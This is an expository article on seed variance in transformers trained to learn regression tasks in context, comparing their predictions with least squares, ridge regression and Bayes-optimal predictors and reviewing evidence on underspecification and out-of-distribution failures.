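# Seed variance and approximate learning in in-context learners

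## What an in-context learner is and what a random seed changes

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to work out a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). For example, a large language model given a few French words with their English translations will translate the next French word. Training produces the procedure that the model uses to get from the examples to the answer, without anyone writing it down. A second training run, started from different random numbers, may produce a different procedure.

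Suppose a model's prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6), followed by the query 5. The rule behind the pairs is f(x) = 2x, so the right answer is 10. If the pairs are instead (1, 4) and (3, 12), the right answer is 20, but the model's weights are the same. Any learning therefore takes place in the intermediate values that the model computes as it processes the prompt. Infinitely many curves pass through (1, 2) and (3, 6), so the answer 10 depends on assuming that the rule is a straight line through the origin. The model presumably gets that assumption from its training prompts.

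### Training a model to learn in context

In-context learning emerges in models trained on general text, but researchers can also train for it directly. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) calls a model trained this way an in-context learner. It is usually a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, in which each position in a sequence can use information from the positions before it. These small models are useful because the experimenter knows the exact right answer to every prompt.

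The standard recipe comes from Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. For each training prompt they draw a random function from a chosen class. In the linear case they draw a vector $w$ of 20 coefficients from a standard normal distribution, which fixes the function $f(x) = w^\top x$. They then draw the inputs, also vectors of 20 normal numbers, compute the outputs, and string everything together as $x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2)$ and so on. The model has to predict each output from the current input and the pairs before it. Training minimises the average loss over all prompt lengths:

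$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(M_\theta(P_0) - y_1\big)^2 + \big(M_\theta(P_1) - y_2\big)^2 + \dots + \big(M_\theta(P_{n-1}) - y_n\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $P_i$ for the first $i$ pairs plus the next input, $y_{i+1}$ for the correct output for that input, and $n$ for the number of outputs to predict. At $i = 0$ the model can only guess, with no example pairs to use. By $i = 20$ it has, in principle, enough pairs to determine the 20 coefficients. A transformer makes all these predictions in a single pass.

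In most of their experiments, Garg and colleagues use a model with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, which is tiny compared with language models, and it is not trained on any text. It trains for 500,000 steps on batches of 64 fresh prompts, 32 million functions in all, which takes about seven hours on one graphics card. To speed up training, they begin with easy prompts, in which only 5 of the 20 input coordinates are non-zero and there are 11 pairs, and add one coordinate and two pairs every 2,000 steps. Training reaches the full problem after 30,000 steps. The schedule is the same in every run on linear functions, so it cannot explain differences between them.

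They also define success. A model $M$ learns a function class in context up to error $\epsilon$, with respect to a distribution of functions and a distribution of inputs, if

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(M(P),\, f(x_{\text{query}}))\big] \le \epsilon$$

when the prompts $P$ come from those distributions and $\ell$ is a measure of error, here the squared error. The bound is on an average, so a model can satisfy it and still be badly wrong on a rare prompt. Two models can satisfy it with the same $\epsilon$ and give different answers to the same query. And it holds only for the distributions named. A prompt from the same source as the training prompts is in-distribution, while one from a different source, with inputs three times as large, say, is out-of-distribution, and a small $\epsilon$ on the former promises nothing about the latter.

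### The target methods

An error figure means little until one knows how low the error could have gone. Researchers therefore compare the learner with a target method, the procedure it is meant to reproduce. Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error on the pairs in the prompt. Ridge regression does the same but adds a penalty on large coefficients. One formula, given by Akyürek and colleagues, covers both:

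$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The rows of $X$ are the inputs, the entries of $y$ are the outputs, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty; $\lambda = 0$ gives least squares. For the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6), $X^\top X = 10$ and $X^\top y = 20$, so the least squares coefficient is 2 and the prediction for the query 5 is 10. With ridge regression at $\lambda = 1$, the coefficient is 20/11 and the prediction is about 9.1.

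That shrinkage is a fault here because the outputs contain no noise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states when each method is right. Without noise, and with enough well-conditioned examples, least squares recovers the hidden coefficients. When both the coefficients and the noise follow normal distributions, ridge regression gives the best estimate. When there are fewer examples than coefficients, many coefficient vectors fit perfectly, and Garg and colleagues choose the shortest.

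The Bayes-optimal predictor is more general. It predicts the expected output given the prompt, $\mathbb{E}[y \mid \text{prompt}]$, by averaging over all tasks in the assumed distribution, with more weight on tasks that fit the pairs. No predictor has a lower expected squared error on that distribution. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) derives two versions. If the coefficients come from a standard normal distribution and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the predictor is ridge regression with $\lambda = \sigma^2$. If training used only a finite list of tasks, the predictor is a weighted sum of those tasks.

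The finite-list predictor and ridge regression can give very different answers. Suppose the list contains only f(x) = 2x and f(x) = 3x, the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt contains the pairs (1, 4) and (3, 12). For the query 5, the finite-list predictor puts almost all its weight on 3x and predicts 15, while ridge regression predicts 19.5, close to the true value of 20. Each is optimal under a different assumption about which tasks can occur. The approximation gap, which is the difference in error between the learner and the target method on the same prompts, is therefore undefined until a target is specified. A gap of zero doesn't prove that the learner and the target agree, since they may be equally wrong in different directions. For that reason, Akyürek and colleagues also measure the squared difference between their predictions.

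### What a training seed fixes

Training a network involves many random choices. A computer makes them with a generator that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. The same seed gives the same sequence and therefore the same training result, but *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) cautions that this holds only if everything else in the environment is also the same. A run is one complete training of a model under a given setup, and the training seed is the number that fixes that run's random choices.

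A random seed mainly changes the starting weights and the order of the data. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, also include random alterations of the training examples, such as flipping an image, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Not every setup uses all of these. Garg and colleagues set dropout to zero, and their main setup has no stored dataset to shuffle, so the seed determines which functions and inputs the model is trained on.

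*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled ten runs of a language model at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, varying both the starting weights and the data order. Other experiments use a separate seed for each. With a 300-million-parameter language model and five runs per condition, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that the standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. Papers also use the word "seed" differently, which can mislead. *Signal and Noise* (2025) uses "seed noise" only for variation from the starting weights and counts data order separately, whereas the seed in *PolyPythias* covers both.

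Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers or actions and receives a reward for good ones, adds another source of randomness. The model samples its own attempts throughout training, so chance differences early on change what it trains on later. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) isolates this exploration as a source of variance, separate from the starting weights and the hardware. This variance can change a study's conclusions. *Why2Speak* (2026) repeated training under two reward schemes with three seeds each, and under the scheme that rewarded accuracy, its score for "behavioral dependence" came out at +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Three runs are a small sample, but they show that a single run is not enough to establish even the sign of the score.

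A seed controls only the random number generator. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for a widely used training library, warns that identical seeds may still give different results on another release or platform, or on a graphics card instead of an ordinary processor. One reason is that computers round their results, so the order in which the hardware adds numbers can change the sum. Summers and Dinneen point out that a seed cannot control this low-level variation, but users can switch it off, which slowed the library they tested by roughly 15%.

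Seed variance is the spread of a measured behaviour across runs that differ only in their training seed. Van der Wal and colleagues express it as a standard deviation.

### Variation between runs, prompts and outputs

An in-context learner with fixed weights can give different answers when the examples in its prompt, or just their order, change. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on open language models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and on GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5. For each task, they took ten sets of examples and put each set in ten different orders. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 percentage points across orders and 2.3 across sets, so reordering the examples changed accuracy almost as much as replacing them.

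Least squares and ridge regression ignore the order of the examples. For instance, (3, 6) followed by (1, 2) gives the same matrix products as the reverse order. So if order affects a learner's predictions on a regression prompt, the learner is departing from the target method. Adding examples does not necessarily remove order effects. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) compared five random orders of the same examples and found that the spread across orders stayed low on classification tasks but grew with the number of examples on reasoning tasks.

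Outputs can also vary when the model and the prompt are both fixed. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software then draws one at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the software always take the most probable token, which should remove the variation but often does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature zero from Qwen3-235B, a large open model, included 80 different texts. The output depended on how many requests the server was handling together, and once He removed that dependence, all 1,000 completions were identical. The small regression learners have no sampling step, since their last layer returns a single number.

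To isolate variation between training runs, an experimenter has to change only the training seed and either hold the prompts and sampling fixed or average over them. Published figures do not always make this variation easy to identify, partly because sampling also has seeds. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports variation from both kinds of seed. On competition mathematics, saved models re-tested under three sampling seeds had standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points, and three separate training runs of the paper's method had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Because these figures are close, some or all of the spread between the runs may be sampling noise.

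*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) groups the variation from sampling answers and from training seeds as "prediction noise", separate from the noise due to the choice of test questions. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) counts both starting weights and the order of prompt examples as "randomness factors". Grouping these sources of variation is sensible for checking whether a benchmark result is real, but less helpful for checking whether two runs have produced, in effect, the same model.

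### Underspecification

Two runs can reach the same training score and still produce different models. Suppose a linear rule has two coefficients and is fitted to a single example, the input (1, 0) with output 2. The coefficients (2, 0) and (2, 7) both fit it perfectly. The two rules agree on any query whose second coordinate is zero, but on the query (0, 1) the first gives 0 and the second gives 7, and the example gives no reason to prefer either.

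*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to whole trained models. A model is underspecified when the training data and objective allow several different models that score equally well, both in training and on fresh data from the same source. Something arbitrary, such as the seed, then determines which of these models training produces.

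D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the data favor the wrong rule. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. One would expect every run on such data to learn the same wrong rule, whereas runs of an underspecified setup differ from one another, and some may be sound.

Training runs that differ only in their seed may all produce in-context learners that use the target method, or they may produce different approximations that match it on familiar prompts but differ from one another on unfamiliar ones. Such inconsistency may rule out their use without additional safeguards in high-stakes settings, where one or a few wrong outputs can cause unacceptable harm.

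## The view that in-context learners recover the target method and runs barely differ

The optimistic view of in-context learners is that training leads a model to the target method, or close enough that the difference rarely matters, and that runs differing only in their seed perform nearly equally. If the first claim were exactly true, the second would follow, because least squares gives one answer to each prompt, so two runs that compute it must agree. The second claim does not imply the first, since runs can earn the same average score without any of them using the target method. The two claims therefore need separate evidence. Evidence for the first comes mostly from small transformers trained on synthetic tasks, and evidence for the second comes mostly from image classifiers and language models.

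### Matching least squares

In the founding experiment, Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on linear functions with 20 coefficients. They divided the squared error by 20, so that always predicting zero scores 1. On fresh prompts from the training distribution, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Taking the square roots of these errors shows that it typically missed by about 14% of the size of a typical output after 20 examples and by about 2.4% after 40. Least squares reaches zero error at 20 examples. With fewer than 20, the transformer's error fell at about the same rate as that of least squares.

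Memorizing the training prompts cannot explain this. Even the best match among the 32 million coefficient vectors in those prompts would leave an error of about 0.2 on a new task. Garg and colleagues also trained a model on only 10,000 distinct vectors, where the best match would leave an error of about 0.5, and that model's error was close to the original model's.

A different method that gives similar answers could also have a low error, so they examined the shape of the fitted function too. They held the examples fixed, moved the query slightly and recorded how the prediction changed. Under least squares, the prediction rises fastest in the direction of the estimated coefficients. The transformer's prediction rose fastest in almost exactly the same direction, regardless of the number of examples.

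Then they changed the prompts without retraining the model.

| Change to the prompts | Error at 40 examples |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| Inputs confined to a random 10-dimensional subspace | 0.00057 |
| Query identical to one of the examples | 0.0005 |
| Example inputs all share one pattern of signs, query does not | 0.004 |
| Coefficients multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 2, 3 | 0.0012, 0.0008, 0.0016, 0.0278 |
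| Inputs multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 2, 3 | 0.30, 0.013, 0.043, 0.58 |

Most of these errors are small, and Garg and colleagues conclude that the model learned linear regression with some generality. But tripling the inputs raised its error almost a thousandfold, although it makes no difference to least squares. When the inputs varied far more in some directions than in others, the model matched least squares up to 10 examples, then fell behind as its error levelled off.

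Noisy outputs provide a subtler test. With noise, the error of least squares rises sharply when the number of examples is close to the number of coefficients, and then falls again. The transformer, trained only on noiseless data, showed the same peak. Ridge regression with the right penalty would have done better, but the training data did not require it. Because the transformer reproduces even this fault of least squares, it is probably computing something close to it.

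Garg and colleagues also found that larger models usually had lower errors, especially on some of the shifted prompts (changes in input scale were an exception). They trained models of 0.2, 1.2 and 9.5 million parameters with three seeds per setting, and the seeds gave similar errors in most cases. Some of the approximation gap may therefore reflect limited capacity, though even the largest of these models is far smaller than any language model in use.

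The same approach also worked for other kinds of function. When only 3 of the 20 coefficients were non-zero, the transformer roughly matched Lasso, a version of least squares whose penalty pushes coefficients to zero. Its errors were 0.58 after 5 examples and 0.09 after 10, against 0.62 and 0.08 for Lasso. On functions computed by small neural networks, it matched a network of the same design trained on the 100 examples in the prompt, with an error of 0.17 for both. On random decision trees, it beat XGBoost, a widely used tree-learning program. After 100 examples its error was 0.12, while XGBoost's was 0.62, or 0.31 when given only the signs of the inputs, which are all that these trees depend on.

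### How attention can carry out gradient descent

These results would be puzzling if a transformer had no means of running a learning algorithm. But it does, and the simplest case fits in a few lines. Gradient descent fits a rule by repeatedly adjusting the coefficients in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Starting from coefficients of zero, one step of size $\eta$ on half the mean squared error over $N$ examples gives

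$$w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i, \qquad \hat{y} = w^\top x_{\text{query}} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i^\top x_{\text{query}})$$

The right-hand formula is a sum of the example outputs, each weighted by how well its input lines up with the query. Attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a transformer, also computes weighted sums. An attention layer computes a query vector for the current position and a key and a value vector for every position, then adds up the values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query. If the keys are the example inputs and the values are the example outputs, the layer performs the gradient step.

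For the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6) and the query 5, a step size of 0.2 gives $w = 0.1 \times (2 + 18) = 2$ and the correct prediction, 10, because the step size happens to suit those inputs. The pairs (2, 4) and (6, 12) follow the same rule, f(x) = 2x, but the same step size gives $w = 0.1 \times (8 + 72) = 8$ and a prediction of 40 instead of 10.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that a single attention layer can do this exactly. Their layer is "linear": it omits the softmax, the operation that normally turns the weights into positive numbers summing to one. A stack of several such layers can take several steps.

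Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, extend the list of methods by proving that transformers can implement least squares, ridge regression, Lasso and logistic regression (a standard method for yes/no outcomes) to good accuracy. Their transformers also work by gradient descent. A model with $L + 1$ layers approximates $L$ steps, and its error grows only in proportion to $L$, so small inaccuracies in early layers do not compound. Like von Oswald and colleagues, they replace the softmax with something easier to analyse. They also construct a transformer that chooses between methods. It runs ridge regression with several penalties, tests each result on held-back examples, and uses the penalty that did best.

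### What training finds

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training produces them, since many other weights could also give low error on the training prompts. Akyürek and colleagues had already constructed transformers that carry out gradient descent and ridge regression, but von Oswald and colleagues point out that trained models may not end up with those weights. Their own construction is small enough to check whether training produces it.

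They trained a single linear attention layer, using five seeds, on tasks with 10 coefficients and 10 examples. They then compared it with one step of gradient descent, with a tuned step size, on 10,000 new tasks. The two made almost the same predictions, and those predictions changed with the query in almost the same way. The trained weights also matched the weights constructed to perform the gradient descent step, after correcting for a difference in scale that doesn't affect the output. Averaging two networks that work in different ways normally produces one that performs poorly, but a layer with the average of these two sets of weights performed as well as either original.

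When they enlarged the inputs, the trained layer and gradient descent got worse together because the step size suited the smaller training inputs, as the prediction of 40 illustrates. This gives the optimist a possible explanation for Garg and colleagues' results on input scale. A learner may fail on unfamiliar prompts because it accurately implements an algorithm with a fixed setting. If so, every run should fail on those prompts in the same way. It is still unclear whether this explains the 12-layer model's failures.

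Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step, replacing $x_j$ with $(I - \gamma XX^\top)x_j$, where $\gamma$ is a tuned number and the columns of $X$ are the inputs. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, which partly corrects for curvature, the rate at which the slope of the error changes. The variant is therefore slightly closer to second-order methods, which use curvature as well as slope. Newton's method, the best known of these, solves a least squares problem in a single step.

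The match was weaker in more realistic models. For a five-layer model, the variant needed its own step size and its own $\gamma$ at every layer, and averaging the weights now raised the error. Restoring the softmax and other standard components weakened the match further. When inputs and outputs were at separate positions, as in Garg and colleagues' prompts, a two-layer model appeared to use its first layer to copy each output next to its input, and it performed like one gradient step rather than two. How long it took to learn this varied greatly from seed to seed.

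There is direct evidence that a single linear layer learns to implement gradient descent. The evidence about the 12-layer transformer is behavioural. Its answers resemble those of least squares, but nobody has similarly shown from its weights that it implements least squares.

### Comparisons with optimal predictors

On the optimistic view, a learner whose error is about as low as any method could achieve has recovered what matters about the target, at least on familiar prompts. The optimist therefore doesn't need to know which algorithm the weights carry out. Akyürek and colleagues compared trained transformers with the Bayes-optimal predictor on regression with a fixed amount of noise and found that they behaved much like it.

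Bai and colleagues made the task harder by mixing two noise levels, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. Each level has a different optimal ridge penalty, and the prompt does not state which level applies. A single transformer came close to the lowest possible error at both levels, which ridge regression with a single fixed penalty could not do. Transformers trained on only one noise level were near-optimal at that level and worse at the other. So these models recover the best method for their training distribution, which may not be the method the user had in mind.

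Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, moved from regression to a choice between two sources. Their two-layer transformer reads 32 labelled examples, each a list of 16 numbers from one of two random sources, and has to decide which source produced a new item. The best possible rule is a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the item is under each source. When the sources share a centre at zero but have different standard deviations, $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$, the logarithm of that ratio is

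$$\frac{d}{2}\log\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} - \frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}\right)$$

where $d = 16$ and $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of the 16 numbers. A positive value favours the second source. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, for example, the rule assigns an item to the wider source when its sum of squares exceeds about 29.6.

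On this task the transformer was right 83.0% of the time, compared with 84.0% for a test given the true standard deviations. The model's outputs also ranked the items almost exactly as the likelihood ratio does, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In a second task the sources had the same spread but different centres, and each prompt shifted both centres by the same random amount. The transformer was right 78.3% of the time on that task, compared with 84.6% for a test given the centres. Chaudhry and Gadkari take this 6.3-point gap as a sign that the model only approximates the optimal rule.

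Most of the gap can be explained more simply by the rival test knowing the centres, which the transformer has to estimate from about 16 examples of each source. Each centre lies at distance 1 from their midpoint. The best estimate of the direction from one centre to the other has a random error with an expected squared length of 16/32 = 0.5, so the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is about $1/\sqrt{1.5} = 0.82$. That lowers the best achievable accuracy from 84% to about 79%, less than one percentage point above the transformer's score. In the first task, the examples supply about 256 numbers from which to estimate each standard deviation, so knowing the true values gives little advantage. On familiar prompts, both results support the optimistic view more strongly than the paper suggests.

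Chaudhry and Gadkari tested unfamiliar prompts by tripling the typical size of the shift. The two sources remain just as easy to tell apart once their positions are known from the examples, but accuracy fell to 64.7%, so there is an approximation gap on these prompts. The 95% interval from three seeds also widened, from ±0.3 to ±4.8 points.

### Why scores vary when ability does not

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) argues that in standard training, most of the variation in scores between repeated runs is due to luck rather than to some models being better than others. Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten categories, changing only the seed. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, and the best run scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the worst.

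To test whether the best runs were really better, Jordan split the test images into two halves. The runs in the top quarter on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other. If those models were better in general, they should have kept their advantage. Across all runs, test-set accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.15 points, but Jordan estimates that the standard deviation would be only 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of such images.

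The size of the chance component follows from one assumption, that the runs are calibrated as a group. For a task with yes/no answers, let $q$ be the share of runs that answer "yes" to an item. Calibration means that among items with the same $q$, "yes" is the right answer for a share $q$ of them. For example, if 30% of runs answer "yes" to each of 100 items, "yes" should be right for about 30 of them.

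Consider the items with a given $q$. A randomly chosen run errs by answering "yes" (probability $q$) when the truth is "no" (share $1-q$), or by answering "no" (probability $1-q$) when the truth is "yes" (share $q$). Its error rate on these items is therefore $2q(1-q)$, and over all items

$$\text{err} = \mathbb{E}\big[2q(1-q)\big]$$

Next, hold one item fixed and look across runs. Some get it right and others get it wrong, like flips of a biased coin. If the truth is "yes", the chance of an error is $1-q$, and if it is "no", the chance is $q$. The variance of a coin flip is the product of its two probabilities, which is $q(1-q)$ in either case. Averaged over all items, that is exactly half the error rate:

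$$\mathbb{E}\big[q(1-q)\big] = \frac{\text{err}}{2}$$

A test score is an average over $n$ items. If errors on different items are independent across runs, averaging divides the variance by $n$ and leaves $\text{err}/(2n)$. If some runs really are better than others, their errors rise and fall together across items, which adds a second term:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\text{test error})\big] = \frac{\text{err}}{2n} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big)\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{true error})$$

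Suppose every run has a true error rate of exactly 10%, and the test has 10,000 items. The second term is zero, and the first is 0.10/20,000 = 0.000005. Its square root is about 0.0022, so measured accuracy varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. A half-point difference between two runs would be unremarkable, even though neither model is better. With only 1,000 items, the standard deviation rises to about 0.7 points.

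Jordan tested the formula on 511 yes/no tasks, made by dividing the ten picture categories into two groups in every possible way. It accounted for 99.6% of the differences in variance between tasks. Errors on different images were also close to independent. For one pair of images, 36.2% of runs classified the first correctly and 60.7% classified the second correctly. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of runs should have got both right, and 21.83% did.

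There are two exceptions, and both matter for in-context learners. The first is unstable training. Jordan adapted two sizes of BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, with 1,000 runs of each. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. The second is test data that differ from the training data. For 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the estimated standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs but 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. Jordan's argument that seeds barely matter therefore applies to stable training and in-distribution tests. It provides little evidence about prompts unlike those in training, where one would most expect in-context learners to differ.

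### Stable averages and unstable answers

Even where the argument applies, it has an awkward consequence. Two runs disagree on an item when one answers "yes" and the other "no", which happens with probability $q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$. Averaged over all items, this is the same expression as the error rate:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{disagreement rate}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[2q(1-q)\big] = \text{err}$$

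Jordan credits this result to Jiang and colleagues (2021) and shows that it also holds for tasks with more than two possible answers. In the example with 10% error and 10,000 items, two runs should disagree on about 1,000 items. On a yes/no task, exactly one run is wrong on each of these items. Each run makes about 1,000 errors in all, so the two share about 500, and each run avoids about half of the other's errors.

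So the assumption that makes the averages reassuring also guarantees that individual answers depend on the seed. Someone comparing two training methods can ignore this, but it matters to anyone whose own case is among the 1,000, because the answer they receive depends on an arbitrary number. The optimist can correctly reply that such disagreements become rarer as accuracy improves. At an error rate of 0.1%, two calibrated runs would disagree on about 10 items in 10,000.

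Language models also get similar scores from run to run while their answers change. In the PolyPythias runs (ten seeds at each of five sizes), van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy and the course of training were generally consistent across seeds. The models began to give non-random answers after about 1,000 steps, close to where earlier research had placed the emergence of in-context learning. The information about grammar and meaning in the models' internal values also developed similarly across seeds.

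The exceptions were two runs of the largest model, which has 410 million parameters. Both had spikes in their training loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. Of the 50 runs, they were the only ones to fall more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on the tasks where the models beat guessing. The failure rate was two in ten at that size, compared with two in 50 overall.

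Agreement on individual answers was only moderate. Van der Wal and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa settled at about 0.5. On four-option questions with answers spread evenly over the options, two runs would then disagree on about 37% of questions. These models are small and fairly inaccurate, so Jordan's argument would predict a high disagreement rate.

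Many researchers treat the seed as a nuisance to average away. For instance, Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) trained small language models on 96 artificial languages in *From Parallels to Divergence* to test which grammars are easier to learn. They used three seeds per language, 288 models in all, and compared the average scores. Averaging is sensible for a question about grammars, since it does not matter which individual model learned what.

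The most favourable recent evidence comes from larger models. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters to write programs, using three seeds for each of three reward rules. Late in training, the 32-billion-parameter models' scores on benchmark problems had a standard deviation across seeds of about half a percentage point or less. Under the strictest rule, for example, they solved 61.6% ± 0.2 of the problems. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.0 points.

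That fits the hope that larger models are more consistent, but the evidence is weak. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the two models differ in origin as well as size. The runs at each size also started from the same trained model, so the seed affected only the final stage of training. This is a much weaker test than PolyPythias, where each run started from its own random weights.

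Zheng and colleagues also recorded how the programs failed. Three runs with almost the same overall score differed noticeably in the kind of mistake they made. On hard problems under the strictest reward rule, 49.0% of attempts failed because the program was wrong, rather than because it was too slow or used too much memory, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points across runs. The differences between reward rules were larger than that, so the paper's conclusions stand.

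## The view that in-context learners learn only an approximation

The sceptical view is that a model learns a procedure that gives nearly the same answers as the target method on prompts like those in training but can be badly wrong on others. A low error on familiar prompts, such as the one Garg and colleagues reported, fits this view as well as the optimistic view that the model learns the target method itself. An experimenter can test between the two views by changing something that makes no difference to the target method. Least squares, for example, works equally well whichever directions the inputs lie in and however large the outputs are, so a learner that gets much worse when only those things change is not computing least squares. Nearly all the evidence comes from small transformers trained on synthetic tasks.

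### Precision on familiar prompts

Transformers and least squares differ in accuracy even on familiar prompts. In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) used almost the same setup as Garg and colleagues, with 20 coefficients, a 12-layer model and up to 40 noiseless examples. The transformer and least squares had similar errors below 20 examples, but above 20 the error of least squares was lower by several orders of magnitude. Training the transformer for two or three times as long made no appreciable difference.

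The ratio is so large because least squares leaves only rounding error when it has enough noiseless examples. Almost any other method would do much worse. Ridge regression, which is certainly an algorithm, also did worse by orders of magnitude in the same experiment. So the result rules out exact least squares, but the transformer may still be running another regression method that comes close to it.

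A remaining error of 2% is harmless in many forecasts, but it can ruin a climate simulation that feeds each result into the next step. With applications like this in mind, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) asked in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* how precise a transformer can get. They gave it easy problems, with 5 unknowns and 20 equations, and increased its depth to 64 layers.

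If each layer performed one step of gradient descent, adding layers would keep reducing the error. If each step halved the error, for example, 32 more layers would divide it by about four billion. In the experiment, error at first fell faster with depth than it would under gradient descent, but it hardly changed between 32 and 64 layers. The best models reached a mean squared error of about $10^{-8}$. Gradient descent reached the limit set by 32-bit arithmetic, which is about a million times lower.

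Liu and colleagues trace the shortfall to two causes, the first of which is the architecture. Gradient descent needs three basic operations: copying numbers between positions, taking linear combinations, and multiplying numbers. Two-layer transformers learned the first two to an error of $10^{-8}$, but on multiplication even an eight-layer model reached only $10^{-6}$. Liu and colleagues also prove that one layer of ordinary softmax attention cannot exactly square its input. If every position holds the same number $u$, softmax attention takes a weighted average of identical values, so its output is a linear function of $u$ and cannot equal $u^2$ for every $u$. The linear attention that von Oswald and colleagues used has no softmax, so it can multiply exactly.

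The other cause is optimisation. An architecture built entirely from multiplications and additions carried out gradient descent to an error of about $10^{-13}$ when its weights were set by hand, but standard training of such architectures reached only $10^{-5}$. The main obstacle was noise in the gradients, which arises because each training step uses a small random batch of problems. Liu and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging successive updates and adjusting the step size according to how well the gradients of different batches agreed. Three-layer models then learned a single step of gradient descent almost to machine precision, and repeating that step solved whole problems to about $10^{-13}$.

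However, they trained those models on the steps of gradient descent, not just on the answers. The earlier experiments did not specify which algorithm the transformers should use, and Liu and colleagues did not get a model to learn a precise one without training on those steps. Their diagnosis is also relevant to seed variance, because the training seed determines which problems go into each batch.

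### Inputs in directions the model never saw

In their central experiment, Hill and colleagues tested a transformer on unfamiliar prompts. They chose 10 random perpendicular directions in the 20-dimensional input space, leaving 10 more perpendicular to all of those. They trained the transformer on prompts whose inputs varied only along the chosen 10, while the coefficients still covered all 20 dimensions. They then tested it on new prompts with inputs from the chosen directions, from the other 10, and from the whole space.

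Least squares passes this test because it treats all input directions alike. For example, the rule might be $f(x) = 2x_1 + 7x_2$, with training inputs such as (1, 0) and (3, 0), whose second coordinate is always zero. If a test prompt contains the example (0, 1) with output 7 and the query (0, 3), the shortest coefficient vector that fits the example is (0, 7). Least squares therefore correctly predicts 21, even though the second coordinate was always zero in training. In the full experiment, 10 examples determine the answer along the unfamiliar directions just as they do along the familiar ones.

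The transformer did well along the trained directions and very badly along the others. When the experimenters mixed the two kinds of input, its error rose steadily with the unfamiliar share. They also tested whether the model runs least squares on the familiar part of each input and ignores the rest, but its errors did not match those of least squares applied to inputs with the unfamiliar part removed.

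The two-coordinate example suggests that the problem is underspecification. Because the second coordinate is always zero in training, the weights that multiply it never affect the loss, so training does not improve them. They may stay close to their random initial values, which depend on the seed. The 10 untrained directions in the real experiment are in much the same position, so they would be a natural place to look for seed variance.

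This result only seems to conflict with that of Garg and colleagues, whose model did well on inputs confined to 10 dimensions. That model had trained on all 20 dimensions, so the confined inputs included no directions absent from its training.

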